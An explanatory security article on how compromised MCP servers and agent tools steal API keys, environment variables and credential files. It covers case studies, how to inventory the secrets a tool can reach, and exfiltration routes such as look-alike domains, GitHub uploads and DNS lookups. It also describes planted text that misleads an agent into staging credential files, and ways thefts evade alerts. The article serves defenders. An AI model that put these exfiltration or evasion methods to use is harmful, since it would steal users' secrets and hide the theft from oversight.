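# Theft of API keys, environment variables and other secrets by compromised AI agent tools

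## What an agent's tools are and where its secrets are kept

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things like read a file, query a database, search the web or send an email. Users often run tools written by people they don't know. Many tools run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, and the same computer stores API keys, passwords and session tokens for the user's accounts on other services. These are all secrets, a term for any value that grants access to whoever holds it. A thief who copies a secret can usually use it from anywhere until its owner revokes it.

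A compromised tool is one that serves an attacker. It can search the web as advertised while copying a key to a machine the attacker controls. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means sending data out of an environment without its owner's permission. The user still gets correct results and sees no sign of the theft.

Agents usually connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure does not show how many people use MCP.

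Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three parts of MCP. The host application is the AI program the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. The host application contains one client per server, a component that carries messages to and from that server. Registration means adding a server to the host application's configuration so that the agent can use it.

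### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user has registered a web-search server and asks a coding assistant whether anyone has reported bugs in a certain library.

1. Before the question arrives, the host application has started or contacted every registered server and asked each one for its tools. The server's answer holds each tool's name, a tool description in ordinary language, and the arguments the tool accepts. The host application merges these lists and gives them to the model.
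2. The user types the question. The host application sends the model the conversation so far, along with the tool list. If the model runs in a provider's data center, the provider receives all of that text.
3. The model picks the search tool and writes a query for it.
4. The host application may show the user the tool's name and the query, and wait for approval.
5. The client sends the server a message with the tool's name and the query. The message does not contain the rest of the conversation.
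6. The server's code attaches an API key to the query and sends both to the search company. The company receives the query, the key and the network address of the machine that sent them. Neither the user nor the model sees this request.
7. The server returns the results as text. The host application adds them to the conversation, and the model reads them and answers the user.

The key in step 6 went from the configuration to the server and then to the search company, and the model never needed it. Telling a model to guard secrets therefore does not protect a key from the server that already holds it.

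User approval, step 4, also protects less than it seems to, because the server's code does whatever its programmer wrote once the user approves a query. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, recommends but does not require that a human be able to refuse a call. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% wait for approval before running a tool. It also found that 90.8% log at least part of what happens, but logs help only after a theft. The sample came from public projects with at least ten stars, so it may not represent the big commercial assistants.

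Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host application enforces that boundary. The host can enforce it for the messages it passes along, but whether it can do so for anything else depends on where the server runs.

### Local and remote servers

A local server is a process on the user's machine. Under the Model Context Protocol's transport rules, the client launches it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that every command-line program has. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the client reaches it over HTTP, as a browser reaches a website.

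The operating system treats a local server as ordinary code that the user chose to run. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes such servers as running under the user's identity and inheriting the user's files and process environment. According to the Model Context Protocol's setup guide, a local server can perform "any file operations you can perform manually." Outsiders on the network cannot connect to the server, but the stdio channel does not prevent the process from opening its own outbound connections.

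The guide's example is a file server whose configuration lists the folders it may touch. The list is passed to the server as an argument, so it restricts access only if the server's own code enforces it, and even code written without malice can do so incorrectly. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in this very server. It compared only the opening characters of a path, so permission for a folder named "project" also opened a neighboring folder named "project-private" or anything else that began the same way. The paper also notes that in typical local setups the approval prompt does not limit which paths the underlying process can open.

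A remote server cannot read the user's disk. It receives the arguments and any token the client sends, but its operator can keep everything that arrives and can change the program at any time. Some servers use OAuth for the token, in which case the user logs in and the client receives an access token limited to certain permissions. Others accept a static key, a fixed string that works until someone replaces it.

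*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covers 7,973 live servers. Of these, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used static tokens or keys. The remaining 40.55% required no credentials, so any client could call their tools. Padilla found a higher share without OAuth, 91.8% of 414 tested servers, but that sample may be skewed because servers that anyone can call are the easiest to test.

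### Environment variables and the configuration file

A local server that calls an outside service still needs a key for it, and usually reads the key from an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts. Any code in the process can read the variable, including every imported library. A process can also pass its variables to the processes it starts, so a developer who opens a host application from a terminal that holds cloud credentials may expose those credentials to every local server. This depends on the host application, which can pass on all of its variables or only selected ones.

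Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of the host applications they studied keep their list of servers in a file. The setup guide shows a typical entry, for a web-search server. It begins with a label for the server, followed by the command npx, which downloads and runs packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. The command's arguments are a flag that accepts the installation without asking and the name of the package. The entry ends with a block of environment variables, including the search company's API key in plain text.

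When the host application starts, it reads the entry, runs the command and gives the new process the key. The key is now in both the server's memory and the file. Any other program running under the same account can normally read the file. A local server can therefore collect other servers' keys without sending them any messages, and the protocol's rule that servers should not look into each other does not prevent this.

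The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 makes the environment the normal place for a local server's credentials. Under its *Authorization* rules, authorization is optional. Implementations that support it over HTTP should follow the specification's scheme, which builds on OAuth. Those that use stdio should not follow that scheme and should "retrieve credentials from the environment." A later draft on the protocol's official site keeps the same wording.

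This makes some sense. MCP began with a single AI application communicating with a local process, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and a program that launches another can pass it a key directly. But keys then accumulate on the user's machine, alongside third-party code that can read them.

The rule covers how a server receives its key, but not where the key is stored beforehand. A launcher could fetch it from an encrypted store when it starts the server, but people often paste it into the configuration file instead. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Of the valid secrets, 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, partly blames popular setup guides that recommend writing keys directly into configuration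 files, command-line arguments or connection strings. The count covers only published files, so it doesn't show how many files containing secrets are on private machines, where a compromised local server would find them.

### How a tool comes to serve an attacker

Some tools are malicious from the start. An attacker writes a server that does something useful, lists it in a registry (a public catalogue of servers) and waits for people to add it to their agents. The server can steal secrets before the agent calls any of its tools. Claude Desktop starts its configured local servers whenever it launches, so the attacker's code can run before the user types anything, without triggering a prompt to approve a tool call.

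An attacker can also compromise a legitimate tool through a hijacked release, by taking over a maintainer's account or build system and publishing a malicious version under the trusted name. Shai-Hulud 2, a worm that spread through npm packages in late 2025, worked this way. It did not specifically target MCP, but npm is one of the main ways local MCP servers are distributed. The sample entry in the setup guide names a package without a version, so it accepts whatever release npm supplies at installation.

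GitGuardian counted the secrets on machines compromised by the worm and found that 44% of the machines held more than ten, and 5% held more than a hundred. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build runners, so the figures are a poor guide to what an ordinary laptop holds.

Sometimes a tool's owner, rather than a hijacker, changes what the tool does after the user has agreed to it. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The owner may have sold the project or planned the change all along. If the server is remote, nothing changes on the user's machine. MCP lets a server change its list of tools over time and recommends that it notify clients that have asked for such notices. But the notices are about changes to the list, so new code behind the same tool name and description need not trigger one.

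A tool that isn't malicious can still leak secrets if planted text misleads the agent that calls it. Agents read web pages, bug reports and documents written by strangers, and instructions hidden in them can influence the arguments a model passes to a tool. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description or output, which is called tool poisoning. Huang and colleagues found an example of a vulnerable tool in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control system. The tool, which stages files (marks them for inclusion in the next saved version of a project), accepted paths outside the project. An attacker who could influence the path could get the agent to stage a credential file from elsewhere on the disk. A second tool, which displays staged changes, would then return the file's contents as ordinary output. Both calls look routine. The secret would then be in the conversation,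 though the attacker would still need a way to send it out.

Flaws of this sort are not rare curiosities. The same researchers catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and tested selected candidates by planting a fake credential outside the area a tool needed for its job. In the main test, a flaw counted only if three things happened:

- An attacker's arguments made the tool return the fake credential.
- A legitimate call still worked inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces on what a program can reach.
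- The same sandbox stopped the attack.

The tests confirmed 150 vulnerable instances, but they covered only promising candidates, so that number is not a rate for MCP servers in general. They also assumed that the agent had already issued the tool call, so they do not measure how often planted text fools a model.

Different defences block different routes. Reading a server's code before registering it can reveal that it was built to steal, but cannot catch malicious code added in a later release. Pinning a tool, which means fixing it to one exact version or file hash, keeps a hijacked release or an owner's later change off the machine. It does not protect a user who pins a flawed version of the Git server, and users cannot pin a program that runs on someone else's computer.

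## Listing what a compromised tool can read

However an attacker gets control of a tool, the damage depends on what the tool's process can read, which is usually far more than it needs. A web-search server needs only one API key, but on an ordinary laptop it can also read the user's SSH keys, the files of unrelated projects and the configuration of every other server. Anyone securing an agent has to start by listing everything its tools can read, including secrets that have nothing to do with the agent.

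Two malicious releases of a Microsoft package contained a list of what to steal, which security companies recovered in November 2026. It is a good first draft for defenders making their own list.

### The agent-framework hijack

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. Developers can install it through agent-framework, a small package that pulls in the toolkit's other parts from PyPI, the public library of Python code. SafeDep, which scans packages for malware, describes an attack on this package in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026). At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, an attacker uploaded an unauthorized version, 1.26.1, containing data-stealing malware. SafeDep flagged it after 22 minutes and PyPI stopped serving it, but at 21:08 the attacker uploaded the same malware as version 1.26.2, under different file names. Both versions were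 gone by 21:30. The package gets about 192,000 downloads a month, and SafeDep could not tell how many people had installed the bad versions.

Nobody has explained publicly how the attacker got in. PyPI listed a second maintainer alongside Microsoft, an account created that same day. SafeDep suspects this account, but PyPI does not publish who uploads a file. On 18 November the account could still publish to five related projects. Installing agent-framework 1.26.0, the last clean version, also installs four of those projects and allows newer releases of them. Pinning to 1.26.0 would therefore not have kept out a malicious release of one of the four, though SafeDep found none.

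*Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), the company's own statement, says the malicious code was in the published packages and not in the source repository. Even a careful developer who read the source on GitHub would not have found it.

Installing the package was enough to activate the stealer. The package included a .pth file, which Python reads whenever it starts, running any line that begins with "import". The stealer therefore ran each time any Python program started in that environment, even one that never used the framework. It then split off into a background process, and builds and tests finished without a visible delay.

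Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, describes what it collected:

- environment variables with names containing words such as TOKEN, SECRET, KEY or OPENAI
- secret-looking values from the environments of up to 300 other processes
- up to 60 credential files (80 in version 1.26.2), including saved logins for Azure, Git, Docker, npm and Hugging Face, and .env files, in which developers keep a project's settings and keys
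- new access tokens, which it requested from Azure for twelve kinds of resource and from the build system Azure DevOps; version 1.26.2 also requested tokens from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system

A search of the disk would not have found the requested tokens, because they did not exist until the thief asked for them. Some of those requests probably failed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found the Azure DevOps request was malformed, and another company, StepSecurity, had not confirmed that any request produced a token. But if the pipeline had put a build's existing access token in an environment variable, that token would still have leaked.

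The stealer sent everything in one web request to webhook.site, a public service for inspecting such requests. This limited the theft, because a free address there accepts at most 100 requests. Read confirmed that the attacker was using a free address and that it captured no more than 50 requests. There may have been fewer victims than requests, since the stealer ran at every Python start and one machine could send several. Each request could carry dozens of working credentials.

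Taylor told anyone who had installed either version to rotate "every credential the environment could access", which means issuing new ones and revoking the old. People can only do that if they know which credentials those are, and it is better to work that out before a theft. The package is a library, not an MCP server, but a local MCP server also runs as ordinary code under the user's account, so it can reach the same kinds of secret.

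### Starting the inventory

The list should have a row for each secret, with its name, its location, the service it gives access to, its permissions and the page where its owner can revoke it. It should not include the secrets' values, because a file containing all of them would be the most valuable target on the machine.

This work is safer to do in an ordinary terminal than through the agent. If the agent runs a command that prints a key, the key enters the conversation, then goes to the model provider and often into a log on disk.

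The next step is to list the tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command "claude mcp list" prints the registered servers. It also tries to connect to the approved ones to report their health, which involves running the code of any local server. If a server is already suspected, it is safer to read the configuration files, which are .mcp.json in the project folder and .claude.json in the home directory. Plugins and an organization's managed settings can also add servers.

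The next step is to note where each server runs. A remote server can take the token the client sends it and whatever the model puts in the tool arguments, so its list is short. FastMCP, a Python framework for MCP, can instead run a server inside the client program's process, where the server shares that program's memory and variables. The steps below are for a local server that runs in its own process without a sandbox.

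### The tool's own variables and the ones it inherits

The first item to list is the key that the configuration gives the server on purpose. It is usually in the entry's block of environment variables, though some people put it in the command-line arguments instead. A thief who has the key can do whatever its permissions allow. A read-only database login lets the thief copy tables, and an administrator's login also lets them delete tables.

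An entry may refer to a variable instead of containing the key. The key is then stored elsewhere, often in a shell startup file (the script a terminal runs when it opens), and the inventory should record that location.

The server may also inherit variables that nobody meant to give it, depending on which library the host application uses to start it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client transports*, the official Python library gives a local server on macOS or Linux only HOME, LOGNAME, PATH, SHELL, TERM and USER, plus whatever the configuration adds. None of these six normally holds a secret. The source code in Model Context Protocol's *stdio* matches this description. It copies a fixed list of variables, then merges the configured ones over them.

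The official C# library has the opposite default. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* says that a server inherits every environment variable of the program that starts it unless the developer turns inheritance off. The page warns that this can leak variables such as AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY, GITHUB_TOKEN and OPENAI_API_KEY, but it also gives a reason for inheriting, which is that some servers fail to start without variables such as JAVA_HOME or the proxy settings. Developers who turn inheritance off can use a ready-made short list, which the page describes as aligned with the Python and TypeScript libraries' defaults, and add what a particular server needs.

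Most of the other software with a documented default limits which environment variables servers receive. FastMCP's local servers do not inherit the shell's variables, and LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, passes a subset. A code change gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex a fixed list of variables to pass, with a comment citing the protocol's guidance that servers inherit only a few.

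A host application can also add secrets to its own environment after it starts. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code takes each entry in the environment variable block of its settings file and writes it into its process environment, which the programs it starts can inherit. A key that someone adds to that block to configure Claude Code itself may therefore reach other programs.

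Defaults change between versions, so checking a running server is more reliable than reading the manual. On Linux, each process has a folder under /proc, and its "environ" file holds the variables the process started with. On Windows, Microsoft's Process Explorer shows the same information. A small test server registered with the host application can also record the names of the variables it receives, without their values. Testing with the host application opened from a terminal and again from its desktop icon can reveal differences, because variables exported in a shell startup file often reach only programs started from a shell.

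Inherited variables differ a lot in what they let a thief do. A model provider's API key lets them run up a bill. A cloud access key may let them copy stored data or start machines.

### Other processes' environments

A short list of inherited variables limits what a server receives, but the server may still be able to read the others. On Linux, a process can normally read the environ files of other processes under the same account. The agent-framework stealer read up to 300 of these files. A server that received only six harmless variables can therefore read the host application's environment, including the keys that the library withheld.

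One way to check is to search the /proc/<pid>/environ files that the account can open and print the names of variables that look like secrets. Each file shows the variables a process started with, so a key that a program added later may appear only in the files of programs it launched afterwards. If the host application runs in a container, the check needs to be repeated inside it, because a container normally hides the processes outside. macOS and Windows have no /proc, but they also let programs inspect other processes of the same user, except for some protected ones.

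This step often reveals secrets unrelated to the agent, such as a database password in the environment of a web application the developer is running in another window. It also reveals the other MCP servers' keys, which are in those servers' environments even if the configuration file contains none.

### Configuration and credential files

Files usually make up the longest part of the list. The host application's MCP configuration file comes first because it can hold a key for every server. In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* that Claude Desktop created this file on macOS with permissions that let any account on the machine read it. Those permissions may have changed since, so the current ones are worth checking.

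Trail of Bits found a worse case in a community-written server for Figma, a design service. The server saved the user's token in a file that every account on the computer could read and, under some system settings, change. An attacker who can change the file can swap in a token for their own Figma account, and the victim then saves confidential designs to that account. So the inventory should also note which credential files other accounts can write to.

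Trail of Bits suggests tightening the file permissions as a stopgap. This stops other users' accounts from reading the files, but not a compromised local server, which runs as the files' owner. The list should also have a row for backups, because automatic backup software may copy these files to cloud storage, as Trail of Bits points out.

Keeping keys in plain files is common practice. *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser for the security company Trend Micro, examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers and found that developers recommend passing secrets through a .env file for 9,294 of them (48%). The usual alternative was to write the key directly into a JSON configuration file. These numbers describe what developers recommend, and some users will have done something safer. Like GitGuardian's count of secrets on public GitHub, they don't show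 how many private machines have keys in plain files.

The stealer's search list is a good guide to the remaining files. It covered the Azure command-line tool's folder and the files .npmrc, pip.conf, .netrc, .git-credentials and .docker/config.json. Other places to list are the .ssh and .aws folders, shell startup files, shell history, and the .env file of every project on the disk, including old projects. A secret scanner that runs locally and masks its results will find keys in unexpected places.

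A useful list records what each file gives access to, because the consequences of theft differ. A thief can use an SSH private key without a passphrase to log in to every server that accepts it. A token for publishing to npm or PyPI is worse in one respect, because a thief can use it to release a malicious version of the victim's package, which leads to many more thefts. The Shai-Hulud worm spread this way.

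### Chat logs

Some users paste keys into the conversation so that the model can pass them to a server, and some tools ask users to do this. Trail of Bits found that the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that any account on the machine could read.

Keys also get into logs without anyone typing them. According to the blogger rentierdigital, Claude Code writes each session to a plain-text file under .claude/projects in the home directory, including the output of every tool call. If the agent opens a .env file or runs a command that prints a token, the log keeps a copy even if the user deletes the original file.

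Many services begin their keys with a fixed prefix, so searching the log folders for those prefixes will find a good share of them. The search should print only file names. Passwords have no such prefix, and the best way to find them is to search for the names of variables that usually hold them. Besides credentials, a thief gets whatever else the user discussed with the agent, which may include source code or customer records.

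### Browser sessions

When a user logs in to a website, the browser stores a session cookie that keeps the user logged in. A thief who copies it can often use the account without the password or the second login step until the session ends. Chrome, Edge and other browsers built on the same code encrypt their stored cookies with a key that the operating system protects, but on some systems any program running under the user's account can obtain that key. Firefox stores its cookies unencrypted in the user's profile folder, so a program running under that account can read them without a key.

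The list should include the browser profiles on the machine and the important accounts logged in under each. Email should come first, because a thief with access to a mailbox can reset the passwords of other accounts. Many services have a page where the user can see and end active sessions. The list should also include any browser that an automation tool has started with a debugging port open, because a local program can connect to that port and read the browser's cookies without decrypting any files.

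### Tokens a tool can request

A tool can benefit from some secrets it can't read, because another program will use them on its behalf or issue a new token. A common example is an SSH agent, which keeps private keys in memory and signs login requests from programs that can reach it. Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* describes coding agents that receive a live connection to the SSH agent, with nothing to stop them from pushing code. The command `ssh-add -l` lists the keys the SSH agent holds.

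Operating-system keychains have a similar weakness. Oliveira and Fiser praise GitHub's command-line tool for keeping its access token in the system keychain rather than a plain file. But the tool also has a command that prints the token, and rentierdigital names that command as one way tokens end up in chat logs. The keychain protects the token from someone who steals the disk or a backup, but a local server that can run the command can still get it. A list of secrets within reach should therefore include every command-line tool's active login.

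Azure can give a cloud machine a managed identity so that programs on it don't have to store a password. A program on the machine can request a token for that identity from a local address. The cloud provider's console shows whether a machine has such an identity and what the identity is allowed to do. Laptops rarely have one, but agents also run on rented servers.

In a build system, the inventory should include jobs that can request identity tokens. On GitHub Actions, the line "id-token: write" in a workflow file grants this permission. Azure exchanges such a token for access if someone has configured it to trust that workflow, so the inventory also needs to include what the trusted identity can do. On Azure DevOps, the inventory should include steps that receive the variable SYSTEM_ACCESSTOKEN.

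These tokens usually expire within hours. That limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but a malicious program that is still running can request another.

### An example workstation

Suppose a developer has registered four local tools: one for files, one for a code-hosting service, one for a database and one for email. All four run under the developer's account with no sandbox. The inventory finds ten credentials, all in plain text:

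- The MCP configuration file holds three: a code-hosting token, a database password and an email token. Each belongs to one of the last three tools, and the files tool needs none.
- The shell startup file exports three: a model provider's API key, a cloud access key and a token for publishing to npm.
- Four are in other files: an SSH private key without a passphrase, a saved Docker login, a saved Azure login, and a payment service's key in the project's .env file.

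The developer opens the host application from a terminal, so the application inherits the three exported keys in its environment. The table compares a library that passes on all variables with one that passes on only the short list.

| Tool | Credentials it needs | In its variables, full inheritance | In its variables, short list | Readable in total, either way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
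| Code hosting | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Database | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Email | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Each of the four tools can read all ten credentials with either library. The short list keeps the exported keys out of the tools' environment variables, but the shell startup file that exports them is an ordinary file in the home directory that any of the tools can open. They can also open the configuration file and the other four files.

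Filtering still helps against accidental leaks. If the database server crashes and sends its developer an error report listing all its environment variables, the report contains one key with the short list instead of four.

The total also assumes that the tool is malicious or hijacked. Planted text could instead trick the agent into misusing an uncompromised files tool that correctly limits itself to the project folder. The agent could then get only the payment key in the .env file through that tool, although the tool's process could have opened all ten. Both numbers are worth recording for each tool, since the first depends on the tool's code and the second on the operating system.

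## How stolen secrets leave and why ordinary alerts miss them

A server that has read a user's credentials still has to get them to the attacker. The transfer gives defenders a chance to notice, because the data usually has to cross a network that somebody can monitor. An organization may have five kinds of safeguard that could stop the theft or raise an alert:

- Antivirus software compares programs with known malware and watches for suspicious behavior.
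- Tool approval prompts ask the user before the agent calls a tool.
- Content filters, often sold as data loss prevention, search outgoing data for text that looks like a secret or a customer record.
- Address allowlists let programs connect only to listed outside addresses. They are one form of egress control.
- Traffic logs record which machine connected to which address, when, and how much it sent. Some also record which program made the connection.

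A tool can steal secrets without setting off any of them, partly because secrets take up so little space.

### How small a theft is

Suppose a process has 40 environment variables of about 100 characters each, or about 4 KB in all. Thieves often encode data in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols and makes the data a third larger. Encoded this way, the variables would take up about 5.3 KB when the thief sends them.

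A developer's normal traffic varies a lot, so the sizes below are assumptions, based on someone who uses a coding agent all day and makes 200 model requests. Each request carries a conversation of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), at about four characters per token.

| Normal traffic | Assumed size | Stolen variables as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model request | 400 KB | 1.3% |
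| A day's model requests | 80 MB | 0.007% |
| All traffic in a day, both directions | 2 GB | 0.0003% |

An alert sensitive enough to flag every 5.3 KB upload would also flag each of the 200 model requests, so people would soon turn it off.

Stealing whole files means sending more data, though credential files are small too. An SSH private key is rarely larger than a few kilobytes. A thief who took 50 files of 100 KB each would send about 6.7 MB after encoding, or 8% of the data in the day's model requests. That might stand out if sent all at once, so a careful thief spreads it over several hours.

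### Why the activity looks normal

Antivirus software can flag a calculator as suspicious if it opens an SSH key and then connects to the internet. A coding tool routinely opens files all over the disk and connects to outside services, so the same behavior is much weaker evidence of theft.

On 23 July 2026, analysts at Elastic, a security software company, traced both a suspicious domain and a group of behavior alerts to the same computer. A program launched by a coding agent had contacted the domain. Elastic's software had been raising alerts on the computer since 20 July, but most concerned tunneling and VPN programs, which developers also use for ordinary work. The analysts say checking the alerts was the hard part because the parent program was a trusted coding agent and the destinations had legitimate uses.

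Approval prompts don't protect against a local server that acts as soon as it starts. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarizes a case that the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026. Two servers on GitHub offered to check a user's reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. When Apiiro started one on Windows, the server downloaded an encrypted file of about 10 MB within about 18 seconds and loaded it into the memory of a hidden process. Before any tool call, this installed a previously unreported password stealer and a program that tampers with the clipboard to divert cryptocurrency payments.

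The malware download in that case was about 2,000 times larger than the 5.3 KB of stolen variables, so such a download can be easier to notice than the outgoing secrets. A server whose code already steals secrets needs no such download.

### Kaspersky's test server

In 2025, the security company Kaspersky built a server of this kind and described it on its research site, Securelist. Its engineers packaged the server for Python as devtools-assistant, installed it on a laboratory machine set up like a developer's workstation, and registered it with Cursor.

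The server offered three tools. One analyzed how a project was organized, another checked its configuration files for bad practices, and the third suggested improvements to the development environment. All three returned results that looked plausible and useful.

Each tool also called a hidden routine that the code presented as collecting project metrics. The routine searched the project and several system folders for .env files, SSH keys, cloud logins, certificates, database connection strings, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied the first 100 KB of each file it found and kept the results for eight hours so that later calls would not cause another burst of disk activity.

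The server removed the secret values from its list of files before using the list to produce results for Cursor, so the user saw a sensible report about the project while the full values stayed in the server's memory. Securelist recommends logging every prompt and response. This helps against instructions hidden in text, but a log of these sessions would have contained only ordinary tool calls and results with the secrets removed.

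The server sent the stolen values out separately, encoded in Base64 inside a message formatted like a repository analysis, with the headers that a program sends to GitHub's API. The code also contained an address for use in a real attack, at github-analytics.com, a name chosen to look like GitHub's. To avoid attention, the server skipped any message that came too soon after the previous one.

The team had used the tools for a while when a network sensor flagged a web request to an odd address that resembled GitHub's. They recorded the traffic with Wireshark, a program that captures network messages, and found several such requests. They decoded one and found an API key and a database address with its password. They then watched the server with Procmon, a Windows program that lists what a process does, and saw it going through large numbers of files. Finally, they read the source code and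 found the hidden routine.

The same team wrote the server and investigated it, and they do not explain what rule set off the sensor. The test therefore shows that a sensor can catch such a theft, but not how often one would. The investigation may also have been easier than a real one, because the team could read the captured message. The address for real attacks used HTTPS, which encrypts the contents, so an investigator would normally see the name of the destination and the amount of data, but not the stolen key.

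The alert also depended on the address looking odd. Attackers can choose a less conspicuous one, and some ways of sending secrets out don't require the user's machine to contact the attacker.

### A direct web request

In the simplest route, which Kaspersky used, the server's code connects to a machine the attacker controls and uploads the data. Most networks let programs make outgoing web requests to any address, so the attacker doesn't have to get around a block.

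OffSeq's *npm Packages Hit with TeamPCP-Style CanisterWorm Malware* describes malicious code in npm packages associated with the company Namastex.ai. The code ran during installation, collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser data, and sent them to telemetry.api-monitor.com. Many legitimate programs send usage statistics, known as telemetry, to addresses with similar names, so someone skimming a log could easily overlook this one. The malware also sent the data to a second address on the Internet Computer, a hosting network that runs on a blockchain.

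The malware encrypted the data before sending it. HTTPS already hides a message from anyone watching the network, but some companies decrypt their employees' web traffic at the edge of the network so that a filter can read it. Such a filter still could not have read this data, because only the attacker had the key to the malware's own encryption. Base64 alone hides data less well because a filter can decode it, although a filter that searches only for the usual form of a key will miss the encoded version.

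An address allowlist would have blocked both destinations, unless someone had listed them. Without an allowlist, the best way to detect the theft is to log which program makes each connection as well as the address it contacts. A developer's machine contacts new addresses all the time, so a new address alone is weak evidence of theft, but it is much stronger evidence when the program is a file server that has no reason to use the internet.

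### A public service that the network already permits

An attacker can get past an allowlist by sending stolen data to a service on the list. GitHub is a common choice, since most developers need it and anyone can store files there.

Upwind's *npm Malware Built for CI/CD and Cloud Compromise* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack in which malicious code in several npm packages stole cloud and GitHub credentials and also targeted AI developer tools. By 19 May, Upwind had found about 1,948 public GitHub repositories connected with the stolen data. One victim may account for several repositories, so this isn't a count of victims. Anyone who found one of the repositories could download its contents.

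The victim's traffic log would show a connection to GitHub, which is routine on a working day. An allowlist filters by address, so it normally cannot identify which GitHub account receives the data. A content filter could read the upload if the company decrypts web traffic and the thief has not separately encrypted the data.

GitHub's records are more useful. Upwind identified the repositories by text that the attackers repeated in them. If the malware uses a stolen token to create a repository in the victim's account, the account's security log records the new repository. A company may not see the log for a developer's personal account.

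Thieves can use other services just as well. The agent-framework stealer used webhook.site, which few companies need to allow. Some Windows malware in the Apex campaign, described below, sent its data through bots on the messaging service Telegram. Blocking a service that nobody needs for work causes little disruption, but a software company can hardly block GitHub.

### Name lookups

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address through the Domain Name System (DNS). The program sends the site's name to a resolver, a server usually run by the organization or its internet provider. If the resolver does not have the address stored, it queries the name server responsible for that domain.

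An attacker can register a domain and run its name server. Malware on the victim's machine then puts a piece of a secret at the start of a name under that domain and looks the name up through the machine's DNS resolver. The resolver sends the full name to the attacker's server. The victim's machine contacts only its own resolver, and the attacker gets the data even if the lookup returns no address.

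A full domain name can have up to 253 characters. If the attacker's domain takes up 20 of them and the malware writes the data in hexadecimal, which uses two characters per byte, each lookup can carry about 114 bytes. The 4 KB of variables in the earlier example would need 36 lookups, and a 40-character key would need one.

Security researcher Alex Birsan showed in *Dependency Confusion* (2021) that code can send data out of well-defended companies through DNS. Birsan uploaded packages to public libraries under names that companies used for their own internal packages, and some of the companies' systems installed the public ones by mistake. The code collected the username, machine name and folder path from each installation. It sent them out through DNS because Birsan expected many of the machines to be behind firewalls. The packages ran inside more than 35 organizations, including Apple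 and Microsoft. Birsan had permission to test these organizations and did not collect credentials. A local MCP server could send out stolen secrets the same way.

An allowlist that covers only web connections does not stop DNS lookups that carry stolen secrets. Many content filters inspect web traffic and email but not DNS. The resolver's query log could reveal the theft, and dozens of long, random-looking names under one unfamiliar domain are a strong sign. A single lookup carrying one short key is much harder to find, since some advertising and security services also use long, meaningless names. Malware can also avoid the organization's resolver by sending encrypted lookups to a public one, and these look like ordinary web traffic going to that resolver's provider.

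### The tool's own function

A tool that sends email, posts messages or uploads files already has a way to send data out, and its author can add another recipient.

A developer used the npm package postmark-mcp to steal emails in September 2025. The package let an agent send email through Postmark, a company that delivers messages such as receipts and password resets for other businesses. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, the developer copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put the developer's address in the blind copy (BCC) field of every email.

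The blind copy went out through Postmark's servers along with the original. The user's machine connected only to Postmark, which the tool needed in order to work, so a traffic log on that machine would have shown nothing new and an allowlist would have had to permit the connection. An approval prompt could have shown the recipient and text the model had written, but the tool's code added the extra address after the user approved the call. The message reached its intended recipient, and the tool reported success.

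Emails can contain secrets, so the theft could expose them without searching the disk for keys. Anyone who receives a copy of a password-reset message may be able to use the link before the account's owner does. Koi advised users to remove the package and rotate any credentials that had passed through email. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not stop copies already installed on people's machines.

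Nobody knows how many people had emails stolen. Koi estimated that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but called this a guess. It assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and treated these as 300 organizations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Download counts do not show how many people use a package, and nobody measured the share in active use or the number of emails sent.

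Accounts also differ on how long the package was harmless. Koi writes that 15 versions worked properly and suggests that such a tool can earn trust over months. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the developer's upload of the package to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for two days. The developer's established GitHub profile, under a real name, may have reassured people more than the package's own history.

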